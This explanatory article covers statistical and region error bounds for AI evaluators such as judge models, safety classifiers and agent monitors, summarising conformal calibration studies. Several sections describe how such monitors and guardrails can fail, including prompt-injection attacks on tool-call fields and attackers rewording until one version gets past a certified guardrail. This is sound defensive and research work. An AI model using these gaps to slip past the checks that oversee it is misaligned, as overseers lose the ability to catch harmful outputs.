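# Guaranteed error bounds on AI evaluators: operating envelopes, fair-use assumptions and drift

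## What does a guaranteed error bound on an AI evaluator promise?

An AI evaluator is a system that gives a verdict on an input or on another AI system's behaviour. One kind, the judge model, is a language model that grades another model's output, such as by marking an answer to a physics question correct or incorrect. A safety classifier labels a message harmful or harmless, usually before a chatbot replies to it. An activation probe does a similar job using a model's internal numerical states, and a runtime monitor follows an AI agent while it works. All of these evaluators can be wrong, and people act on their verdicts, as when a company releases an answer, blocks a message or halts an agent.

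An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A missed detection occurs when it passes something bad, as when a classifier labels a harmful message harmless or a judge accepts a wrong answer. Blocking a harmless message or rejecting a correct answer is a false alarm. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. For example, a classifier that flags every message never misses a harmful one. A claim about "the error rate" therefore means little until its maker specifies which error.

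An error bound is a proved upper limit on an evaluator's error. Most evaluators come with a test result instead. Suppose a safety classifier has labelled 1,000 test messages without a mistake. Getting from that result to a limit on future errors requires assuming that the testers drew the messages independently and at random from the same source as future traffic, and that nobody adjusted the classifier after seeing them. Under those assumptions, if the true error rate were $p$, the chance of 1,000 correct labels would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls just below 5% at $p = 0.3\%$. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is 0.3% or less. At a rate of 0.3%, a classifier that labels a million messages a day could still make about 3,000 errors a day.

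Without the premises, the same clean record puts no limit on the error rate. If every test message came from one English-language benchmark, the error rate on Portuguese messages could be anything. A bound therefore always comes with an operating envelope, the declared inputs and conditions under which its maker claims the bound holds.

### The two forms of bound

A region bound covers every input in a declared set. Write $f(x)$ for the evaluator's verdict on input $x$, $y^*(x)$ for the right verdict, and $E$ for the set of inputs in the envelope. In its strictest form the bound reads

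$$\text{for every } x \in E: \quad f(x) = y^*(x).$$

A judge that gives numerical scores might have a looser version, in which its score stays within some $\varepsilon$ of the right score for every $x$ in $E$. Neither version involves frequencies. The bound holds however many inputs the judge evaluates, even when an adversary searches for the worst input in $E$. It is difficult to establish because someone has to prove it for all of $E$ and specify the right verdict for every input in it.

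A statistical bound limits the average error over a distribution $P$ of inputs paired with their right verdicts. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, it reads

$$\Pr\Big(\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big] \le \alpha \;\Big) \;\ge\; 1-\delta .$$

The inner part limits the average error to $\alpha$. The outer probability concerns the random draw of labelled examples used to derive the bound, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence. Suppose $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$. If a team repeated the entire procedure many times with fresh examples, the resulting evaluator's average error would exceed 1% in at most one repetition out of twenty. The 5% is a share of repetitions, not of verdicts. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from labelled examples, give guarantees of this general kind on average error.

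A classifier can satisfy a bound on average error even if it misses every harmful message. If one message in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that labels every message harmless has an average error of 1%, so it satisfies a bound of $\alpha = 1\%$. For a safety classifier, the useful bound is on the rate of missed detections, with $P$ restricted to harmful messages.

A region bound can yield a statistical one. If inputs drawn from $P$ fall inside $E$ at least 99% of the time, and every verdict inside $E$ is correct, then the average error over $P$ is at most 1%. The converse does not hold, because a classifier with a 1% average error still makes mistakes on some inputs, and an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. The average error over $P$ is still 1%, but the attacker's inputs are not drawn from $P$.

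### Conditional accuracy in measuring instruments

An accuracy claim for a measuring instrument is normally a guarantee that holds only under declared conditions. The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines a rated operating condition as one that must hold during measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. Such conditions generally give intervals of values for the quantity being measured and for influence quantities, such as temperature, that affect the reading but are not what the instrument is meant to measure. The vocabulary also defines the maximum permissible error as the most extreme error, relative to a known reference value, that a specification or regulation allows.

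European law uses both terms in one rule. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers water meters, electricity meters, taximeters and other instruments, requires that the error not exceed the maximum permissible error under "rated operating conditions and in the absence of a disturbance". Annex I sets a separate performance requirement for disturbances, which are influence quantities outside the rated conditions but within further limits set by law. Beyond those limits, the general rules set no numerical maximum for the error, although a utility meter's errors outside its controlled range must not be "unduly biased".

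The manufacturer has to declare the meter's operating environment. For temperature, the general rules offer upper limits of 30, 40, 55 or 70 °C and lower limits of 5, −10, −25 or −40 °C. A meter declared for −10 to 40 °C that misreads at −30 °C has not broken the accuracy rule. Unless an instrument-specific annex provides otherwise, testers vary one influence quantity at a time and keep the rest near their reference values, so the tests don't cover combined effects. A safety classifier would have a similar gap if it were tested on long messages and on slang, but not on long messages full of slang.

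The European Union amended the directive with *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which has been in force since 9 April 2026 and which member states must apply from October 2028. The amendment keeps the basic rule and extends the directive to new instruments, including the measuring systems in electric-vehicle chargers. The base error limits for these systems depend on the current. In the most accurate class, the limit is ±0.5% over the normal range and ±10% at the lowest currents the system registers. In the least accurate class, the limits are ±2% and ±25%. A bound can therefore vary across its envelope. An evaluator could likewise have one limit for short messages and a looser one for long ones.

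The amendment also requires a device that determines the calorific value of gas to detect and record when it is operating outside its stated ranges. A charger's measuring system may not exploit its permitted error or systematically favour one party. An error bound alone does not give an evaluator's users these protections. For example, a classifier can stay within a 1% limit on missed detections even if all its misses involve the same kind of threat.

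The comparison with meters has limits. A thermometer can show whether a meter is inside its temperature range, but no instrument that simple can show whether a message is "an ordinary billing question". Evaluators also often produce categories, while meters produce quantities. Metrologists have started to address classification. The draft fourth edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) put to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps both rated operating conditions and maximum permissible error. It adds a chapter on examining "nominal properties", which have no numerical order. The chapter defines examination uncertainty and examination calibration, but has no entry for a maximum permissible examination error.

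### Operational design domains

The operating conditions for automated driving are closer to those for a judge or a classifier, because roads and weather are hard to describe with a short list of numbers. Engineers in that field use the term operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, or the presence or absence of certain traffic and road features. One of its examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has almost the same definition.

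An ODD specifies the operating envelope, the conditions in which the designers meant the system to work. It does not set an error limit, so separate evidence is needed to show how well the system works in those conditions.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, provides a taxonomy and a format for writing down an ODD. It distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will be deployed. According to the standard, in all practical cases an ODD definition will fail to cover everything that can occur in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objective boundary between the two and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it. However, the standard's stated scope excludes requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes. A manufacturer can follow the format and specify a rainfall limit, but how the vehicle should measure rainfall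 is outside that scope.

SAE International gives the example of a highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature carries on, using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they disappear again for longer, it prompts the human to take over. Brief changes like the first do not necessarily count as leaving the ODD, because the driving system determines when a change calls for fallback. This tolerance is sensible for a car, which can't stop at every patch of worn paint, but the proof doesn't cover an input even just outside $E$, however briefly the evaluator meets such inputs.

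Under safety guidance from the University of York, an automated vehicle should operate safely inside its defined conditions, detect when those conditions stop holding, and then reach a safe state, by handing control to a human or by other means. An error bound on an evaluator corresponds only to the first requirement.

### What remains when the assumption fails

Software engineers can express promises of this kind as assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract, written $A \Rightarrow G$, promises that a component delivers guarantee $G$ whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption $A$. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defines this precisely using traces, which are records of all of a component's inputs and outputs. The component satisfies the contract if every trace whose inputs conform to $A$ also conforms to $G$. For an evaluator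 with a region bound, $A$ includes "the input lies in $E$" and $G$ is "the verdict is correct". For a statistical bound, $A$ includes "inputs come from $P$" and $G$ is "the average error is at most $\alpha$", again with confidence $1-\delta$.

In logic, an implication is true whenever its first half is false. So when the assumption fails, the contract isn't broken, but it guarantees nothing. If a classifier has a bound for English messages and misses a threat written in Tagalog, the bound still holds, but that doesn't help the user. The same logic allows worthless contracts. If the envelope is empty, any evaluator satisfies any region bound, including one that allows no errors. An advertised error of 0.1% therefore can't be compared with an advertised error of 1% until both envelopes are known.

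A program can still give the right answer when one of its assumptions fails. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of a small program that adds up the distance along a path of GPS points. The assumption is that each point sits on its own line and consists of a time, a latitude and a longitude. If a new sensor adds an altitude to every point, the first version reads the altitude as the next timestamp, and a monitor checking for plausible values will probably raise an alarm. The second version ignores the extra number and computes the right distance. If the line breaks disappear instead, the first version is unaffected, but the second reads one point, discards the rest and returns a wrong distance, and no alarm goes off. Whether a violation was harmless, caught or undetected depended on details of the code that the contract does not cover.

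They propose strengthening the specification to $(A \Rightarrow G) \wedge (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$, so that the system delivers the guarantee when the assumption holds and raises an alarm when it doesn't. Engineers can verify the first half before deployment, but the second half needs a check at run time because $A$ describes surroundings that the designers don't control. The GPS program with its missing line breaks shows that such a check can itself have gaps.

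### Fair-use assumptions

Some conditions in $A$, called fair-use assumptions, concern how people use the evaluator, and inspecting a single input can't show whether they hold. One is that the evaluator's version stays fixed. The proof of the bound covers a particular judge model with a particular prompt and threshold, so it no longer applies if the provider quietly updates the model. Another is that nobody selects inputs by the evaluator's own verdicts. If a developer generates fifty answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, that answer is not an ordinary draw from the fifty, even if all fifty are ordinary.

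Meters come with similar conditions. Annex I of the directive requires accuracy to remain stable over a period estimated by the manufacturer, provided the instrument is properly installed, maintained and used. Software critical to the measurement must carry an identification, and evidence of any intervention must remain available for a reasonable time. These software requirements come close to the fixed-version assumption and add a way to check it.

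### Calibration data and the three kinds of shift

Statistical bounds need one more assumption, which links past examples to future ones. The past examples form the calibration set, the labelled data that a developer uses to set the evaluator's threshold and prove its bound. For a safety classifier, this might be 2,000 old messages that trained staff have marked harmful or harmless.

Error bounds usually extend from calibration to deployment by assuming that the examples are exchangeable. This means that if $Z_i$ is the $i$-th input together with its right verdict, the $n$ calibration examples and the next deployment example, $(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1})$, have the same joint distribution in every order. The assumption holds by construction if one week's messages are shuffled, the first 2,000 are labelled for calibration, and the classifier runs on the rest. If the labelled messages come from January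 and the classifier runs in June, the assumption holds only if the joint distribution of messages and right verdicts has not changed. Exchangeability is weaker than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next.

The assumption can fail in several ways, which are easier to distinguish if we split the joint distribution into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs that arrive, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the right verdict for a given input.

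Mixture shift is a change in the proportions of known groups of inputs. For example, a judge that errs on 0.5% of general questions and 4% of programming questions has an average error of 0.85% when programming makes up 10% of the traffic. If programming grows to 40%, the average rises to 1.9%, even though the judge's error rate within each group is unchanged.

Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a chatbot's users might start writing in slang that was rare when staff labelled the calibration set. The definition of a harmful request hasn't changed, but the classifier now has to process wording it has rarely been given before. Mixture shift is a special case of covariate shift when the input reveals which group it came from. When it doesn't, for example because students and criminals send identical requests, a change in the groups' proportions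 can also change the correct verdict for a given text.

Conditional shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, and it can occur while the inputs look the same. For example, suppose a judge checks answers to the question of who leads a certain country, and then an election replaces the leader. The answer that the judge previously marked correct is now wrong, even though the text of the question and answer hasn't changed. Detecting the shift therefore requires fresh labels or other outside information.

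## How is a bound on an evaluator's average error derived?

The simplest derivation is for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in testing, like the classifier that labelled 1,000 messages correctly. The same reasoning gives the number of examples needed for any limit. Suppose a safety classifier flags all of $n$ independently drawn harmful messages. If its true miss rate were above $\alpha$, the chance of this clean result would be below $(1-\alpha)^n$. The developer can therefore claim a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, with confidence $1-\delta$, once $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. Taking logarithms gives

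$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, a 5% limit needs 59 examples and a 0.1% limit needs 2,995. A limit ten times tighter needs roughly ten times as many examples. Only harmful messages count towards $n$, because the bound is on missed detections. If one message in a hundred is harmful, a developer who samples ordinary traffic has to label about 300,000 messages to find 2,995 harmful ones.

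*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the same formula to the false alarms of activation probes that monitor AI agents. One of the four test settings had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. A 10% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

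If the classifier misses some of the messages, the developer can use the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the highest miss rate at which the probability of seeing no more misses than were observed is at least $\delta$. With one miss, the developer needs 93 examples instead of 59 to establish a 5% limit.

Like the 1,000-message example, the calculation assumes that the test messages are drawn independently from the same source as later traffic, and that the classifier and its threshold don't change once the developer has seen those messages. Test messages can easily fail to be independent, since 59 rewordings of one threat are closer to one example than to 59. The labels must also be correct, because the formula counts only disagreements with them. If the labellers and the classifier both overlook a kind of threat, those misses aren't counted.

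### Conformal risk control

Developers usually want to use labelled data to choose the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that allows this and still limits the expected error.

It starts from a score. Say the classifier gives each message a suspicion score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, and flags the message when $s(x) \ge 1-\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ makes the classifier stricter. The next ingredient is a loss for each harmful calibration message: $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the classifier misses message $i$ at setting $\lambda$, and 0 if it flags it. The developer then picks the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

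$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

With 500 harmful messages in the calibration set and a 2% target, the rule allows at most 9 misses, even though 10 would be exactly 2% of the set. This is because $(9+1)/501$ is just under 2% and $(10+1)/501$ is above it. If losses can be as large as $B$, the added 1 becomes $B$.

The +1 stands for the next harmful message, whose loss is not yet known. If the developer could see that message too, they could choose the smallest setting $\lambda'$ at which the average loss over all $n+1$ messages is at most $\alpha$. If the messages are exchangeable, the next message is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The real rule counts the next message as a miss, which is the worst case, so the setting it produces is at least as strict as $\lambda'$. A stricter setting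 can't increase the loss, so the expected loss under the real rule is also at most $\alpha$.

This proof requires the calibration messages and the next message to be exchangeable, but not independent. The scoring function must also stay fixed, because retraining the classifier on the calibration messages would make them unlike the next one. The labels must still be correct.

The last step of the proof works only if the loss never rises as the setting gets stricter. This is true of missed detections, because flagging more messages can't create a miss. But when a judge answers only if it is confident, for example, the share of wrong verdicts among its answers can rise or fall as the confidence threshold goes up. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that can rise in this way, the expected loss under the rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever the target.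 *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, and the second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. Other losses can therefore qualify if their stability is proved in another way.

### The smallest error limit that a calibration set can support

Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the left side of the rule equals $1/(n+1)$, so this method can meet a lower target only with an evaluator that flags everything.

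This floor matters most for rare categories. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that act through tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment. Each call has fields, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page may be able to change one of them. The paper sets a separate error limit for each type of field. "Target" fields, such as an email's recipient, had 145 to 531 calibration examples per model, so the floor was between 0.2% and 0.7% and a 1% limit was possible. Credentials had between 0 and 22 examples. Their average floor ranged from 6.7% for one model to 63.6% for another, so a separate 1% limit was not possible. The method pools such rare fields with other high-risk ones, which gives a limit for the pool but not for credentials alone.

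They could have calibrated on all fields together and had plenty of data, but the limit would have been much looser for target fields. Target fields made up about 12% of the total, so if every violation fell on them, a 1% limit over all fields would permit a violation rate of about 8% in target fields. In one of their benchmarks, a method with a 10% limit on the overall rate kept that rate at 2.9% while letting through every attacked target field.

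Rahman and colleagues also note that one agent run can contain several fields of the same type, and that these may be correlated. Correlated examples provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the true floor may be higher than $1/(n+1)$.

### ConformalGuard

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses the +1 rule to limit false alarms in email filtering. It calibrates the filter on 2,000 legitimate emails. For each new email, the filter counts how many of these have a suspicion score at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 2,001. With a 1% limit, the filter acts only if the result is 0.01 or less, which means at most 19 of the legitimate emails scored at least as high.

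They compared this with a threshold tuned on a separate validation set, using scores from three models. Recall in the table is the share of phishing and spam emails that the filter caught.

| Scoring model | False alarms, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal | Recall, tuned threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
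| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the false-alarm rate fell from four times the target to just under it, and recall fell by about six percentage points. With GPT-4o, the filter missed more than a third of the cases it had previously caught. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o as a scorer for a 1% limit.

The difference lies in how finely the models score. BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, but Claude gave only 11 and GPT-4o only 10. When hundreds of emails share one score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none. A threshold set at the 99th percentile can land inside a group of equal scores and flag the whole group, which probably also explains the 4% false-alarm rate. Bad luck in sampling is an unlikely cause, because a true rate of 4% would put about 68 false alarms among the validation set's 1,705 legitimate emails, and a 1% target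 allows only 17. If ties are the cause, much of Claude's improvement came from treating them cautiously, and only a little from the +1.

Finer scores recovered some of the loss. The researchers ran GPT-4o three times per email with some randomness and averaged the results, which produced 105 distinct scores. The conformal rule then had a recall of 73.2% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a user could not have learned about the poor recall from it.

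### Expected error and high confidence

The +1 rule can support a 5% limit with 19 clean examples, since $1/(19+1)$ is 5%. The formula at the start of this section required 59 because it gives a different guarantee.

Conformal risk control limits the expected error, where the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new example (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Suppose many developers each draw 19 harmful messages and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The miss rate averaged over developers is 5%, but the chance that a given developer has a miss rate above 5% is $0.95^{19}$, about 38%. With 59 messages, the miss rate exceeds 5% for only 4.8% of developers, so a developer can be 95% confident that its own miss rate is at most 5%.

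The spread also appears in experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a system that marks tumour pixels in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, more than 40% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of this spread came from the limited number of test images, but the method allows individual splits to exceed the limit. In the email study, calibrating the BERT filter on only 100 legitimate emails gave an average false-alarm rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

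A company that calibrates a classifier once and runs it for a year depends on a single calibration set. If that set happens to be unrepresentative, a bound that holds only on average across developers' calibration sets gives the company little assurance. A high-confidence bound is usually more useful for a safety classifier, though it requires more data.

It also takes a stronger assumption. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for a high-confidence bound on the population error rate. For example, if someone picks one harmful message at random and copies it 59 times, the copies are exchangeable because swapping them changes nothing. But a classifier that misses 30% of harmful messages still has a 70% chance of flagging all 59 copies.

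### Testing many thresholds

The exact binomial bound gives a high-confidence bound for one threshold fixed in advance. A developer who tests many thresholds and keeps one that passes is more likely to accept one that is too lenient, because each test has a chance of up to $\delta$ of passing such a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows that the chance of at least one false pass can grow to $1-(1-\delta)^N$ for $N$ thresholds. With 20 thresholds that are all too lenient, independent tests and $\delta = 5\%$, that chance is 64%.

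One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the $N$ candidates at the stricter level $\delta/N$. Its cost shows in the number of clean examples needed:

| Error limit | Expected error only | 95% confidence, one threshold | 95% confidence, 20 thresholds with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 |

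Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of several ways to choose settings with a high-confidence bound. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, typically from the strictest to the most lenient. The developer then tests each threshold in turn at the full level $\delta$, stops at the first failure, and may use any threshold that passed before it.

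This works because the procedure can accept a threshold whose true error rate is above $\alpha$ only if it passes the first such threshold in the order. The chance of that is at most $\delta$, no matter how many thresholds come after it.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that the argument holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the sequence. An unfortunate order can only make the procedure stop early. The argument fails if the developer chooses the order after seeing which thresholds do well on the calibration data. The scoring function must also be independent of those data, so a developer who combines several scores into one has to fit the combination on other examples.

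At the strictest thresholds, a judge answers only when it is extremely confident, so it may accept too few calibration cases to pass the test, even if it makes no errors. The procedure would then stop at the first step. Kotte therefore skips thresholds that accept fewer than 20 cases. This rule depends only on the scores, not on which answers were wrong.

### Judges that can abstain

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply fixed-sequence testing to judge models that compare two answers and pick the better one. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is at least $\lambda$. Otherwise it abstains, or passes the pair to a stronger judge. The bound reads

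$$\Pr\big(\text{verdict} = \text{human preference} \;\big|\; \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha ,$$

and holds with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. For each threshold, the method counts the accepted calibration pairs on which the judge and the human label disagree, and computes the exact binomial bound from that count.

The method is valid for any confidence measure, but a poor one forces the judge to abstain often. Models' own probabilities were overconfident, so the researchers instead show the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences and ask it to predict that annotator's choice. They repeat this for up to five annotators and average the probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

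The method then chains three judges, from the cheap Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that the earlier judges passed on to it, and each uses a third of $\delta$. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so if all three are within the limit, the chain is too.

The procedure was repeated on 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with 500 calibration examples and $\delta = 10\%$. On a set of summaries with a 90% agreement target, the chain met the target in 90.8% of splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. On chatbot conversations with an 85% target, it met the target in 91.0% of splits and gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs. Both success rates are close to the guaranteed $1 - \delta = 90\%$.

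Simpler methods did much worse. One method, trusting GPT-4 whenever its stated probability reached the target, met the target in 42.0% of splits for the summaries and 0.1% for the conversations. Another chose the most lenient threshold whose calibration error was below $\alpha$, with no allowance for chance. With GPT-4 as the judge, it succeeded in 47.5% and 54.4% of splits. A rate of about half is expected, since an estimate without a safety margin is too low roughly as often as it is too high.

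The models in this study are old, but the derivation doesn't depend on which judge is used. A more lasting limitation is that the bound is on agreement with human preferences, usually those of a majority of annotators. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer, a judge that shares their mistake counts as correct. The judges tended to abstain where people disagreed more. On average, 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the judges abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others.

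Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that when a judge chooses the best of several answers, its confidence becomes a worse guide to its accuracy as the number of candidates grows. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had the lower agreement rate. For one judge, this happened for 14% of pairs with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. They treat a steady relationship between confidence and accuracy as an assumption of the guarantee. Kotte proved that fixed-sequence testing remains valid without this assumption, so its failure should mainly reduce the number of cases the judge can decide.

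Their own method first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It then picks from the shortlist with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, or abstains. If the favourite is no more likely to be missing from the shortlist when the judge is confident, agreement is at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)$, or 90.25% when $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 5%. The researchers support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it.

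### A guardrail without a score

Some evaluators return only a verdict. A language model told to answer "block" or "allow" has no threshold to adjust, and many providers don't expose the probabilities behind the answer. A developer can still change the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to block. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) showed how to choose this prompt so that, with high confidence, missed attacks stay within a limit.

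They split their data three ways: 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certifying them and 20% for a final test. In their first method, CPS, an automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts using only the first part. CPS then uses the second part to compute the exact binomial bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate. Prompts have no natural order from strict to lenient, so CPS uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta = 10\%$ by 20 and tests each prompt at 0.5%. Among the prompts that pass, CPS selects the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. If none passes, it returns nothing.

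A prompt can miss a larger share of attacks and still pass when the certification set is larger. The Deepset collection of attacks on chatbots left 149 attacks for certification. To pass at a 10% limit, a prompt could miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%. The BIPIA benchmark, in which attackers hide instructions in outside text such as emails, left 903, and a prompt could miss a little over 7%. CPS certified no prompt on Deepset at the 10% limit with either of the two judge models tested.

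A second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to certification results. Without restrictions, this would invalidate the bound, because the prompts would gradually adapt to the certification data. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives from that data. It first estimates a bound for each new prompt from the training data, then checks the estimate against the certification data. If the check succeeds, the search receives only confirmation. If it fails, the search receives a rounded figure and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

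On BIPIA, with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, the final test gave these results:

| Limit on missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless inputs allowed | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

The starting prompt missed 38% of attacks and allowed 93% of harmless inputs. CPS certified a prompt in 8 of the 12 combinations of two judges, two datasets and three limits, and CRISP certified one in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test.

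A single test can't show whether the 90% confidence is right, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 fresh splits of BIPIA, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit. At the 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed. The procedure is therefore cautious, which leads its users to block more harmless inputs than the limits require.

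The limits are loose for a security product, since a certified limit of 10% still allows one attack in ten to get through. The certificate also no longer holds if the judge model or the mix of attacks changes, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps rewording an attack until one version succeeds.

### The least a judge must abstain

A guardrail can meet any limit on missed attacks by blocking more. A judge that must be right in both directions doesn't have this option, so if it is wrong too often, it has to abstain. Kotte uses a short calculation to derive the minimum rate at which it must abstain.

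Let $\mu$ be the judge's error rate if it answers everything, $\alpha$ the limit on its error rate when it does answer, and $p$ the share of cases it answers. Errors in the answered cases make up at most $\alpha p$ of all cases. Errors in the remaining cases make up at most $1-p$, since at worst every one of them would have been wrong. Together they account for all the errors, so

$$\mu \;\le\; \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

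With a base error of 24% and a target of 10%, the evaluator must abstain on at least $0.14/0.90$, or 15.6%, of cases. Abstaining on 14% isn't enough, even if all of those cases would have been errors, because it leaves 10 errors in every 86 answers, which is 11.6%. Under the same assumption, abstaining on 15.6% leaves about 8.4 errors in 84.4 answers, which is 10%.

The result holds for any confidence score and any amount of calibration data, so no method can get below the floor. But it requires knowing $\mu$ for the cases the judge will face. If $\mu$ is estimated at 24% from 1,000 labelled examples, allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate with 95% confidence lowers the provable minimum to about 11.3%.

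The 24% figure is the error of a 72-billion-parameter language model in Kotte's tests on extracting names from news text. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error of 42%, so it must abstain on at least 35.6% of cases. The same algebra applies to judges.

A judge can reach the minimum abstention rate only if its confidence score makes it abstain solely on answers it would get wrong, and real scores are far from that. In the chatbot comparisons of Jung and colleagues, GPT-4 disagreed with the human label about 22% of the time when it answered everything. A judge with that error rate would have to abstain on at least 8% of pairs to meet a 15% error limit. Their chain of judges, which relied mostly on weaker models, abstained on 37%.

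## Can a bound cover every input in a declared region?

Unlike the bounds on average error, a region bound needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, so it holds even against an attacker who always sends the worst input in the declared set. The hard part is describing that set. Engineers who verify image classifiers usually start from one picture and declare all pictures that differ from it by a tiny amount in each pixel. These look alike to a person, so they should all get the same label. This approach doesn't carry over to text, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a message can reverse its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. A safety team would like a bound for "all threats of violence", but that phrase is too vague for a proof.

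### A box around known harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, describe the region inside the classifier instead. Their classifiers work in two stages. A language model first turns the prompt into a list of $d$ numbers, its internal representation $x$. A small final layer, the classification head, then computes the score

$$\sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

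where the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold $\tau$.

The researchers ran known harmful prompts through the language model, recorded their representations and drew a box around them. The box contains every $x$ whose coordinates satisfy $l_i \le x_i \le u_i$. The lowest score anywhere in it is

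$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b\Big).$$

If this is above $\tau$, the classifier flags everything in the box.

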